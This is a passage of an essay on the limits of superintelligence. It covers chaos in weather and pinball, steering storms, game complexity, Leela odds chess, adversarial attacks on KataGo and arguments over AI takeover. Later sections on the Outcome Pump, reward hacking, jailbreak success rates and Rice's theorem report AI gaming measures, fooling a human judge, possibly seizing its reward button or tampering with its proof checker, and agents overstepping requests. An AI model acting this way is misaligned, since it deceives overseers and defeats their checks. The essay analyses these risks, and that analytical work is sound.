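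These experiments have neither overturned nor confirmed the horizon. They show that one model can follow the real weather for nearly four weeks from some starting states, but nobody has found such a state without knowing the weather in advance. On the other side, Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that the evidence for rapid small-scale growth relies heavily on physics-based simulations, which have their own faults. The answer makes little difference to the couple. Even with hindsight, the tuned forecasts had lost their whole advantage by about day 37, although the tuning had stopped at day 32 because the computer ran out of memory.

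Claims about the limits of weather forecasting deserve some suspicion. One earlier estimate was that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. This was based on searching the records for a day almost identical to today and seeing what happened next. Neural networks instead learn how weather changes, which takes only about 40 years of records.

### What AI has gained so far

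Most forecasts fail well before two weeks, so they have room to improve whichever theory of the horizon is correct. In August 2026, *Nature* published results from a Google DeepMind model that forecasts hurricanes and other tropical cyclones. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 storms. Its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which Google DeepMind equates to about a decade of ordinary progress. It also generates 1,000 possible futures for each storm, so forecasters can see unlikely but dangerous ones.

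In the 2026 season up to 6 September, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). When Hurricane Isaias approached the Gulf Coast in October, conventional models predicted a landfall too far west and at least a day late. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that, three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the actual location.

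The model is less impressive at predicting how strong a storm will be. Up to September, it only matched the official forecasts, and a system that blends several models and corrects their biases did better than both. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that it did worse than the official forecast for Isaias. Its predictions can also jump around from one run to the next. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, the model's average error was the lowest of any forecast, but the human forecasters settled on the right track sooner, which matters to officials deciding whether to evacuate an island.

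The extra day came from a better model, not more accurate instruments. A superintelligence might gain several more days the same way, but with each gain, a larger share of the remaining error would be measurement error, which thinking cannot fix.

### From pinball to brains

In their essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue against the idea that a superintelligence would have almost unlimited power. They imagine a mind whose intelligence and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics. It would have little advantage over people at noughts and crosses, because people already play it almost perfectly, or at predicting a chaotic system, because no mind can do that well for long.

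Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. If a player knows the position to within a tenth of a millimetre, the uncertainty reaches about a centimetre after three bounces. If a machine measured it to within the width of an atom, a million times more precisely, the uncertainty would reach 2.4 cm, roughly the size of a bumper, after about 12 bounces. Still more precision wouldn't help, because under the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain, and the prediction would fail after a similar number of bounces.

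Outside influences also limit prediction. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of people standing near a billiard table makes an ideal ball's path uncertain after six or seven collisions. To predict the path for longer, a machine would have to track the people as well.

Single neurons and small networks of neurons can also behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, because it couldn't always foresee how they would respond to what it said or showed them.

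The evidence for this is much weaker than for the weather. Meteorologists have calculated how fast errors grow in their models, but nobody knows how long an error takes to double in a whole brain. Heninger and Johnson themselves leave open whether an atom-sized disturbance ever grows large enough to affect what a person does or dies out first.

Chaos also leaves a lot predictable. Anyone can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, and a neighbour can predict that a commuter will catch the 8:14 train on Monday. A fraudster who sends a million emails needs to know roughly how many people will reply, but not which ones. In conversation, a manipulator can hear each answer before choosing the next sentence, and so has to predict only one reply at a time. These examples are consistent with Heninger and Johnson's conclusion, which is only that chaos would make "precise, long-term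 control" of a person harder, but a machine could do a great deal of harm or good without that kind of control.

Unlike clouds, people can hear a prediction and change their plans because of it, which makes them harder to predict. This matters most when the person is a rival.

### Steering without long predictions

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that controlling something usually means avoiding situations that require a brilliant prediction. A pinball player can trap the ball on a flipper and aim, instead of predicting where it will go after 12 bounces. Similarly, the couple could book an indoor venue.

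People may still be able to steer a chaotic system that they can't avoid. Someone can balance a broom on one hand for minutes without knowing which way it will lean in ten seconds, by watching it and moving their hand slightly whenever it starts to fall. If weather errors double every two days, a machine that corrected them daily would only have to cancel errors that had grown by about 40% since the last correction. If it waited 20 days, an error would be about a thousand times its original size.

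Engineers have a method for this called model predictive control. A controller measures the system, predicts what will happen over a short period, chooses the correction with the best predicted result, applies it, then measures again. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) describes the method as especially suitable for chaotic systems such as the weather, because each new measurement lets the controller correct for errors in its last prediction.

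Researchers often try such methods first on three equations that Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of moving air. Their solution traces a path shaped like a butterfly's wings, circling one wing for a while and then switching to the other at irregular times. In *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024), Yohei Sawada, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, uses small corrections to keep the path on one wing, without needing to predict its exact position far ahead.

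The corrections can even be smaller than the disturbances. In *Partial control of chaos* (2018), corrections of no more than 0.055 keep the Lorenz system out of an unwanted state despite random disturbances of up to 0.080. This works because the controller keeps the system within a "safe set" of states instead of trying to cancel each disturbance. The set is chosen so that after any disturbance, a small enough correction can return the system to some state in the set.

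### Weakening a storm

The real atmosphere is far more complicated than three equations. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) applied Sawada's method to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger its winds tend to be. The researchers aimed to raise the simulated storm's central pressure from about 955 hectopascals to 960 by removing water vapour from the air just above the sea.

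The controller could not see the storm directly. It received measurements with random errors and kept 100 simulated copies of the storm, each slightly different. Every hour for three days, it did the following:

1. It used the new measurements to bring the copies closer to the storm.
2. It ran all the copies forward by one hour.
3. It looked for differences between the copies that went with a higher central pressure an hour later. If the copies with drier air at one spot tended to end up with weaker centres, drying that spot in the real storm should help.
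4. It calculated how much to change each spot by treating the target of 960 as if it were a measurement from an hour in the future.
5. It dropped every change except removing vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the centre, and kept only the spots where the expected effect stood out most clearly.

The six versions of the experiment differed in how many spots the controller could treat, and the storm weakened in all but the one with the fewest. The most useful places to treat were about 250 km from the centre, where drier air meant less energy for the thunderstorms around the eye. The method can work by treating less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, while an earlier proposal to weaken storms by cooling the sea would have needed about 100,000.

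The measurements would be harder to get than the forecasts. The controller received wind, temperature and humidity readings every 10 km across a square 2,000 km wide, and at 25 heights. That makes a million points and three million readings every hour. Weather services launch balloons from roughly a thousand places worldwide, mostly twice a day. Satellites and aircraft supply much more data, but not at this density and accuracy throughout a storm. A superintelligence might manage with fewer readings by inferring the rest. But the experiment also made the controller's job easier, because its copies obeyed exactly the same equations as the storm, whereas no model matches a real storm exactly.

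The nudges are small compared with the storm, but they would take a lot of machinery. The controller removed about half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that is nearly 300,000 tonnes of water. Condensing that much vapour in an hour would release heat at a rate of about 200 gigawatts, equal to about 6% of the world's electricity generation, and machines would have to carry the heat away. They would use less electricity than that, because good refrigeration equipment moves several units of heat for each unit of electricity. A typical hurricane releases heat about 3,000 times as fast. Chaos therefore lets the controller steer a storm with far less energy than the storm releases, but it would still need an enormous industrial plant that could move around the storm every hour.

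Reducing evaporation would take much less energy. Sawada and colleagues estimate that the change amounts to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25–50%, and thin chemical films have cut it by up to 50% in ideal conditions. A film one molecule thick over 1,000 square kilometres would weigh only about two tonnes. But wind and waves tend to break up such films, and nobody knows how well they would work on a stormy ocean or what they would do to marine life. Sawada and colleagues do not claim their method is practical yet.

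A superintelligence could help with much of this by designing better films, sensors and controllers. It would still have to build the equipment, get it to the storm and find out whether the intervention had worked. In September 1961, an aircraft carried eight canisters of silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and another aircraft then measured weaker winds near the eye. The US government's Project Stormfury continued such experiments for about two decades without establishing that seeding weakens hurricanes. Storms strengthen and weaken by themselves, and nobody can rerun a real one without the silver iodide. Sawada and colleagues could compare their treated storm with an untreated copy only because both were simulations.

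Every correction would also change the weather elsewhere. Because weather is chaotic, drying the air near one hurricane would, within a few weeks, change which towns around the world had rain and perhaps where later storms formed. The machine could keep correcting the weather in the places it was looking after, but it couldn't predict whether the changes everywhere else would be for the better.

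## Wishing to beat an opponent

Many wishes are for something that other people want too, such as political office, control of a market or a win at chess. Some of these wishes can't be granted together. Two candidates can't both win the same election, even if each has a superintelligence. When only one side has a superintelligence, its plan still has to work against people who are trying to stop it.

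### An answer to every reply

A plan for beating an opponent needs an answer to everything the opponent might do, unlike a delivery route, which is a single list whose length anyone can find by adding up the distances. Suppose each chess player always has 30 legal moves, which is roughly typical. "White can force a win in three moves" means that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move such that, for every further reply, White has a winning move. Checking a plan for this win move by move means following 30 × 30, or 900, lines of play. A plan to win in ten moves has about 20 trillion lines, and for a win in 40 moves the number of lines has 58 digits.

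Some games have a simple winning rule, and we can see that it works without going through all the possible games. Suppose two players take turns to remove one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player can take one match, then reply to each of the opponent's moves by taking enough to make the two moves add up to four. The opponent therefore faces 20 matches, then 16, 12, 8 and 4, and the first player takes the last match.

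No fast method can do the same for every chess position on boards of every size. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that working out who can force a win takes exponential time as the board and the number of pieces grow. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go, under Japanese rules, two years later. These results are stronger than NP-hardness because they don't depend on any unproven conjecture, such as P ≠ NP. The proofs show how to set up a position that White can win exactly when a given, exponentially long computation outputs "yes". A fast method for judging positions would therefore give the results of all such computations quickly, which a version of Turing's do-the-opposite argument shows is impossible.

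The theorems apply to a superintelligence, but they don't cover chess on the ordinary 8-by-8 board. That board has a finite number of positions, so a big enough table could list the best move in each one. Computers have built such tables for positions with up to seven pieces. A game starts with 32 pieces, and nobody knows for certain whether White can force a win.

### Playing better than the other side

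Chess engines still beat human players, because winning doesn't require solving the game. An engine examines the most promising lines, estimates who is ahead at the end of each, and wins if it makes fewer or smaller mistakes than its opponent.

The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76% of the points, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. According to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best engines are above 3600. That gap predicts a score of about 98% for the engine, although engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines.

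A small advantage on each move becomes a larger one over a game, and an even larger one over a match. Gwern calculates that an engine with a 94% chance of winning each game against Carlsen at his best would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

The engines are still not perfect. The final of an engine championship in April 2026 ended 59–41, according to the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). The engines play each opening from both sides, so two perfect players would have tied.

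### Giving away a knight, a rook or a queen

A strong chess player can give a weaker one a chance by starting without one of the pieces, which is called giving odds. The odds also roughly measure how much material superior skill can replace.

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that learned by playing against itself. Its developers have trained versions of it to play from a piece down, and the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers. The table shows some of their results against people.

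| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time per player | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, grandmaster (2687) | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 6 wins, 4 draws, no losses |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Lost the match |
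| A rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 (average 2714) | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem (average 2166) | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster (over 2700 at blitz) | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

The Lenderman result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost 14–2 at blitz when Leela started without a knight. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura also lost 9.5–4.5 when Leela started without a rook, a handicap he had expected to help him more than it did.

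People do much better with more time. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Liang won none of his ten games at three minutes but won one and drew three of his other four. Benjamin, with an hour, won his match. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* reports that Leela scored evenly without the knight that starts near its king but struggled without the other one.

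The Jerusalem games, in November 2025, had prize money and precautions against cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates from them that in slow games an extra rook makes a player rated about 2400 even with Leela, and an extra knight does the same for a player rated about 2600. By the Elo formula, a grandmaster rated 2700 with an extra rook should then score about 85% against Leela. At blitz, Leela beats such grandmasters even when it starts without a rook, with a performance rating of 2909, compared with 2321 in Jerusalem. Thinking time may not explain all of that gap, because Leela tends to do better against stronger players. It accepts early draws that weak players are happy to take, and its performance rating against the titled players in Jerusalem was 2417.

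In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the player started without one knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only Xiong succeeded. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela often steered games into blocked positions, where the player had to give back some of the extra material to make progress. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

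A player who starts a queen or rook down should lose to perfect play, so Leela's developers tune it to choose moves that make the opponent's task difficult. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman defends a Leela move that allowed a forced checkmate over one that would only have lost a rook. Losing the rook would have been practically the same as resigning, but even a grandmaster might miss the sacrifice needed for the checkmate.

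Skill can therefore make up for missing material only if the opponent makes mistakes. A superintelligence with only a king left would lose to any competent club player with a king and queen. A strong player with an extra rook still makes enough mistakes to lose at blitz, but a grandmaster with the same advantage and 90 minutes to think probably doesn't.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best Go programs have a weakness that people can exploit without a head start. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily beat the program trained to defeat KataGo.

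In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts have learned this attack and can play it without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The table gives the attackers' success when the defending program examined 65,536 positions before every move. KataGo needs only about 64 per move to play better than any person.

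| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo practises on examples of the trap | 56% |
| An attacker and a defender train against each other for nine rounds | 42% |
| A different type of neural network replaces KataGo's | 78% |

All three attackers used a variation of the ring. The defending programs had learned to stop the versions they had seen, but changing the ring's size or the stones inside it fooled them again. People find these differences trivial, and an experienced player can easily teach a beginner to avoid the trap.

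The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the nine-round defender, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender examined 4,096.

Typical cases of the travelling salesman problem are easier than the worst ones, which helps in practice. In a game, however, an opponent can steer play towards the rare positions that a program handles badly. KataGo's results against ordinary players are a poor guide to how it will do in those positions.

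The attackers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, and could look up how its network evaluated any position. A real rival might not have these advantages. A superintelligence could keep copies of itself away from its rivals and change its play after a loss. A superintelligence would also find it harder to attack a person this way, because the person would notice being played thousands of times. It would have to practise on a model of the person, which might not share the person's weaknesses.

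### Bluffing and taking sides

Chess players can both see the whole board, but in games where players hide information or move at the same time, even a perfect player may be unable to win. In rock–paper–scissors, someone who rolls a die to choose each move will win, lose and draw equally often on average, whatever the opponent does. A superintelligence could beat people who choose their own moves, because they fall into patterns, but it couldn't expect to win more often than it loses against someone who uses a die.

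Poker programs use the same idea. They bluff at random, at calculated rates, so that an opponent who works out their strategy still can't exploit it. Programs that play this way have beaten top professionals at two-player poker. Tseng and colleagues note that a related method works for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces that has 10¹⁷⁵ times as many possible lines of play as Go.

With three or more players, there may be no safe strategy. Suppose three people must divide £300 by majority vote. Any two of them can split the money and leave the third with nothing. However clever the third person is, they can get a share only by persuading one of the others to side with them.

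AI can sometimes do that too. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. It scored more than twice the average of the people it played. But these players didn't know they were dealing with a machine, and each round of negotiation lasted only five minutes.

### Barak and Edelman on long-term strategy

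The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that AI's advantage shrinks as plans get longer. They accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields, but point out that its human rivals will have AI tools of their own. They ask readers to imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

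Barak and Edelman distinguish between work that people can judge when it is finished, such as software or a bridge design, and strategies that nobody can judge until years later. They expect AI to excel at the first. For the second, they argue that the world is too unpredictable for elaborate plans to help, so beyond some point the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. A human chief executive could then make the long-term decisions with little loss and leave the rest to AI.

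Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores from the Swedish army. Men who later ran large companies had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1%.

This is weak evidence. The cleverest candidate is rarely also the most persuasive and experienced, so a company that wants all three qualities will usually choose someone with less than the top score, even if cleverness matters a great deal. The scores are also no evidence about minds far outside the human range.

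Readers of Barak and Edelman's essay on LessWrong raised better objections. One was that an AI with no advantage in long plans would use short ones, such as breaking into computer networks. Another was that wealth and technology accumulate, unlike the weather, which returns to its average. If an AI-run company improves its product by 2% more than its rival every month, after five years its product will be more than three times as good relative to the rival's, even if nobody planned more than a month ahead.

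Barak and Edelman can reply that the human-run company would have AI engineers too, and could improve just as fast. The dispute comes down to whether people with AI tools can keep up with AI alone. In chess, teams of people and engines used to beat engines playing alone, but Barak and Edelman say that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after engines improved sharply in the late 2010s, presumably because the people no longer helped. A person who has to approve every decision may also slow the team down, which matters most in fast contests such as defending a network against an attack. Another reader pointed out that the tools may also be unreliable.

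Another reply on LessWrong was that people have an advantage that doesn't depend on skill, because others would rather deal with them than with an AI whose aims they can't be sure of. Allies, voters and investors can decide a contest, as in the vote over £300. Edelman, posting as benedelman, adds that the methods people use to restrain one another, including the threat of mutual destruction, could also stop an AI with harmful aims. But he thinks this works only if the AI isn't much more capable than the people and machines opposing it.

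The events of 2026 fit Barak and Edelman's prediction in one respect. AI's most striking successes were mathematical proofs, which a computer can check as soon as they are finished, while the results of long trials of AI-designed drugs are still pending. But we would expect the same if AI were equally good at long-term strategy, because a ten-year plan that began in 2026 can't have succeeded yet.

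The proofs also make it harder to say what counts as long-term. A reader of the original essay objected that mathematics depends on long-term plans, citing Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone could tell whether it would work. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Thinking faster can shorten a project from decades to days, but it doesn't make outside events such as elections happen sooner.

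### How politics and business differ from a board game

Barak and Edelman argue that long-term strategy is hard for AI to learn by trial and error, because a government can't rerun a decade the way a chess program can return to a position and try a different move. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of ruining it, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps, so a learner rarely sees a successful attempt.

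It is also hard to find out who is better. Leela's odds versions played more than a million games in two years, but a contest between companies lasts years. If an AI-run company would beat a similar human-run one 60% of the time, showing this with reasonable confidence would take around 200 such contests.

People in politics and business can also change the rules. Unlike a losing chess player, a company that is losing to an AI-run rival can merge with a third company, sue, or lobby for a law against AI-run companies. The AI has more options too, such as buying the rival instead of beating it, or offering a deal that leaves both better off.

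Chess players normally start with equal forces, but someone who wishes to rule a country may start with no party, money or army, while the current government has all three. The odds matches give a rough idea of how much skill makes up for a missing rook, but nobody has a similar estimate of how much would make up for not having an army.

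## Wishing for what one really wants

Chess players know exactly what they are trying to achieve, because the rules define checkmate. Someone who wishes for a happy family or a good evening has no such definition to give a machine. If the specification assumption fails, and people ask for something other than what they want, even a machine that can do anything will disappoint them.

### The Outcome Pump

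Yudkowsky wrote a well-known story about this problem in 2007. Its imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, contains a tiny time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the pump keeps resetting time until that outcome occurs. If the user asks for heads and tosses a coin, they always see heads. The pump can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. If it resets time after 99% of heads but only 1% of tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

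The pump could grant some wishes that are hard to compute, even though it has no mind and makes no plans. The host of the three-table dinner could seat her guests at random and have the pump reset time unless all enemies sat at different tables. This would not work for dinners where a random seating is too unlikely to separate them, because the pump would break down first.

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is inside. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, which quickly increases the distance. The pump nearly always resets futures in which somebody presses its regret button, but a burning beam flattens the user before they can reach it.

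The user could add a rule against explosions, but then the mother might fall from an upstairs window and break her neck. Each new rule excludes one disaster the user has thought of and leaves all the others possible. A human rescuer doesn't need these rules, because blowing up the building would never occur to them.

### How long a safe wish would have to be

Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He measures size by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A million sevens have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million digits rolled on a ten-sided die have high complexity because almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them.

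The wisher has to describe every judgement they would make about every way the rescue could go. They want their mother alive, unburned and not traumatised. They would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but probably not the death of a stranger. Yudkowsky argues that a complete description would be finite but very long.

He argues from examples and doesn't estimate the length. A long list of judgements can also have a short description. Suppose rescues differ in 20 yes-or-no ways, such as whether the dog survives. That makes 2²⁰, or about a million, possible rescues. If each feature added or subtracted a fixed amount of value, 20 numbers would be enough to value every rescue. In real judgements, the value of one feature can depend on another. For example, a stranger's death may seem more acceptable if the stranger volunteered. The description therefore needs more than 20 numbers,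 but perhaps far fewer than a million.

A safe wish may not need the full description either. One reader of the story observed that the hardest preferences to guess are often the ones that matter least. A genie might not know whether someone would prefer to live 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death or 201 years with a 21% chance, but the wisher would hardly mind if it chose wrongly. The genie could easily rule out an outcome they would object to, such as being turned into a fungal colony to extend their life.

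The wisher could also avoid describing the outcome at all. In the comments under *Using computers to find a cure*, its author suggests setting the pump to bring about a future in which the user presses a button marked "I am satisfied". The user presses it if the mother comes out safely, or if a die comes up six, say, ten times in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 60 million. If a freak accident that pressed the button were a thousand times less likely than that, the pump would almost always produce the sixes instead. The user might still press the button by mistake, for example during a stroke, so the proposal includes a password and medical monitors. This method replaces the long description with the user's judgement, which helps only if they can tell in time whether the outcome is good.

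### Understanding a wish and aiming at it

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the story because people were citing the story as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He called that obviously false and pointed out that the pump isn't an AI. The story was about how complex human values are, which affects how hard it is to give a machine the right goals, and not about what a machine could understand.

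Some readers disagreed with parts of this account. One noted that another of Yudkowsky's early posts linked to the story while discussing people who make wishes to an imagined AI, so it was reasonable to read the pump as a stand-in for an AI.

Matthew Barnett, who had criticised MIRI's arguments in 2023, accepted the story but not the larger argument people had built on it. If designers had a program that could reliably rate how good any outcome was, they would no longer have to put all of human morality into a machine. They could give the machine a short instruction to maximise the program's output. Barnett thought language models such as GPT-4 had brought such a program much closer.

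Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a program's output directly to what an AI wants. Something physical, such as a person pressing a button, has to convey that output, and the AI might learn to drug the person or seize the button. Another reader compared Barnett's program to a formula that identifies the ideal genome for growing meat in a vat. The formula is little use to a biologist who can't control which genes the cells end up with. Barnett was more optimistic, because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one and people can use other AI tools to help.

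This dispute concerns only one way a wish can go wrong. The user of the pump states the wish badly, since distance from a building is not the same as safety. Somebody else might state a wish correctly but be unable to check whether the machine has granted it. "Choose the rescue that will leave her healthiest in ten years" is a sensible request, but only one rescue can happen, so nobody will find out how the others would have gone. A machine may also understand a wish perfectly but aim at something else, just as a taxi driver paid by the mile may take a long route while knowing that the passenger wants the short one.

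More intelligence helps a machine guess what a badly worded request means, but doesn't correct a wrong aim. When results are hard to check, more intelligence could help the machine find better evidence or produce more convincing fakes. Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence to work out what people mean, but this works only if its builders have already made it aim to do what they mean, which they must do without its help.

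### When a stronger search gives a worse result

Developers usually train an AI on something they can measure instead of what they want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that developers use user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and automated tests as a stand-in for working software. Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure in a way its designers did not intend. In an early example, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. In another, an AI that was supposed to grab a ball with a simulated claw held the claw in front of the ball, which fooled the person judging into thinking it had succeeded.

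Suppose a town council wants cleaner streets and measures success by the drop in complaints about litter. A machine considers ten plans and correctly predicts how each would affect the number of complaints.

| Plan | Fall in complaints (the test) | Fall in litter (the true value) |
|---|---|---|
| Put up posters | 5% | 4% |
| Add more bins | 30% | 31% |
| Sweep twice as often | 45% | 44% |
| Visit schools | 15% | 14% |
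| Fine people who drop litter | 25% | 20% |
| Organise volunteer clean-ups | 20% | 22% |
| Charge a deposit on bottles | 40% | 42% |
| Give dog walkers free bags | 11% | 12% |
| Sweep every night | 52% | 50% |
| Close the complaints line | 100% | −20% |

If the machine looks only at the first three plans, it chooses to sweep twice as often, and litter falls by 44%. If it looks at all ten, it closes the complaints line, and litter rises by 20% because the council no longer learns where litter is piling up.

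The order of the list doesn't matter much. If the machine picks one plan at random, litter falls by 22% on average. If it takes the best-scoring of several random plans, the average fall is 25% with two plans, 23% with three and 13% with five. Comparing a few plans helps at first because the test is a good guide to most plans, but comparing more makes the machine more likely to find the one plan on which the test is badly wrong.

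A superintelligence would be very good at finding the plan that scores best on a test. This causes no problem when the test is exact, as it is for a salesman who cares only about the length of his route. When the test is flawed, people can inspect the winning plan before carrying it out. Any councillor would refuse to close the complaints line, and the machine would then suggest sweeping every night, which is the best plan on the list. Inspection works less well when there are billions of plans and the flaws are harder to see.

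The council could also use a language model as its test, which is close to what Barnett had in mind. The model would probably reject the closure too, but people can trick language models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, covers a November 2026 contest in which people tried to make 24 models break their rules. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least. Even at 0.3%, a search that tried a thousand tricks would find about three that worked.

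### Rice's theorem

Instead of checking each plan, people might try to check the machine itself before they switch it on. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits this. It covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

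Suppose a laboratory wants a checker that can read any ordering program and determine whether it would ever order poison. For any program P, one could build a program Q that runs P with its output hidden, then orders poison if and only if P stops. Checking Q would therefore show whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker can't exist.

But the laboratory needs only one program that it can trust, not a way to check every program, and it can have that program built to make the proof easy. The program's last step could compare each order with a list of 50 permitted chemicals and block everything else. Reading that step is then enough to prove that the program never orders a poison, however complicated the rest of it is. The laboratory could also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and reject any program that gets this answer.

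Such a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. The laboratory's proof that the program never orders poison would still hold if two harmless chemicals on the list made a poison when mixed, or if the machine persuaded an assistant to buy poison elsewhere.

Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that a general method for keeping AI under control would solve the halting problem, and so cannot exist. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that Rice's theorem does not necessarily make it impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. He thinks proofs may well be possible for particular systems and particular wishes, such as a proof that people can switch off a machine that learns what they want by observing what they do.

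Fox still calls proof "a tremendously high bar". It requires a precise statement of the wish, and he quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's warning that "everything is vague to a degree you do not realize" until you try to make it precise. This vagueness is a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem to proving that a machine will do what its owner really wants, because an engineer can choose a program that is easy to analyse but can't prove that it has a property nobody knows how to state.

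### Is a literal-minded genie easy to build?

*Using computers to find a cure* argues that a genie that does what people say is no simpler to build than one that does what they mean. A machine that accepts spoken wishes has to work out what caused the sounds it receives, from the vibrations in the air back to the speaker's tongue, brain and ideas. The better it does this, the more information it has about what the speaker had in mind.

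When someone says "cure cancer", the possibility of doing it by killing everyone has no influence on why they say it. The machine would have to solve a separate and difficult problem to get from that sentence to that plan. The post suggests that people think the literal genie would be easier to make because it would be a worse product and sell for less.

One reader asked who had ever claimed otherwise, since Yudkowsky's pump doesn't take instructions in English. Its user shouts "Get my mother out of the building!" only for luck. The argument therefore applies to the genie of folk tales but not to the pump, whose user turns the wish into a score that leaves most of it out.

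Another reader suggested a dangerous wish that might require little understanding of people, to prove some theorem using any resources in the outside world. A third turned this into a film plot in which the machine enslaves humanity to build more processors, until the hero proves the theorem with pen and paper and the machine prints the proof and stops. A fourth objected that the machine wouldn't stop, because it could never be completely certain that its hardware had checked the proof correctly, and could always build more to check again. The post's author thought the machine would be more likely to tamper with its proof checker than to look for a proof.

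Reports from users fit the post's argument quite well. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The largest category is overeagerness, at 43% of reports, while only 6% involve reward hacking. Unlike a literal genie, an overeager agent does more than its user asked. Nobody has verified these reports, though, and users can't report cheating they don't notice.

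### How often AI agents cheat

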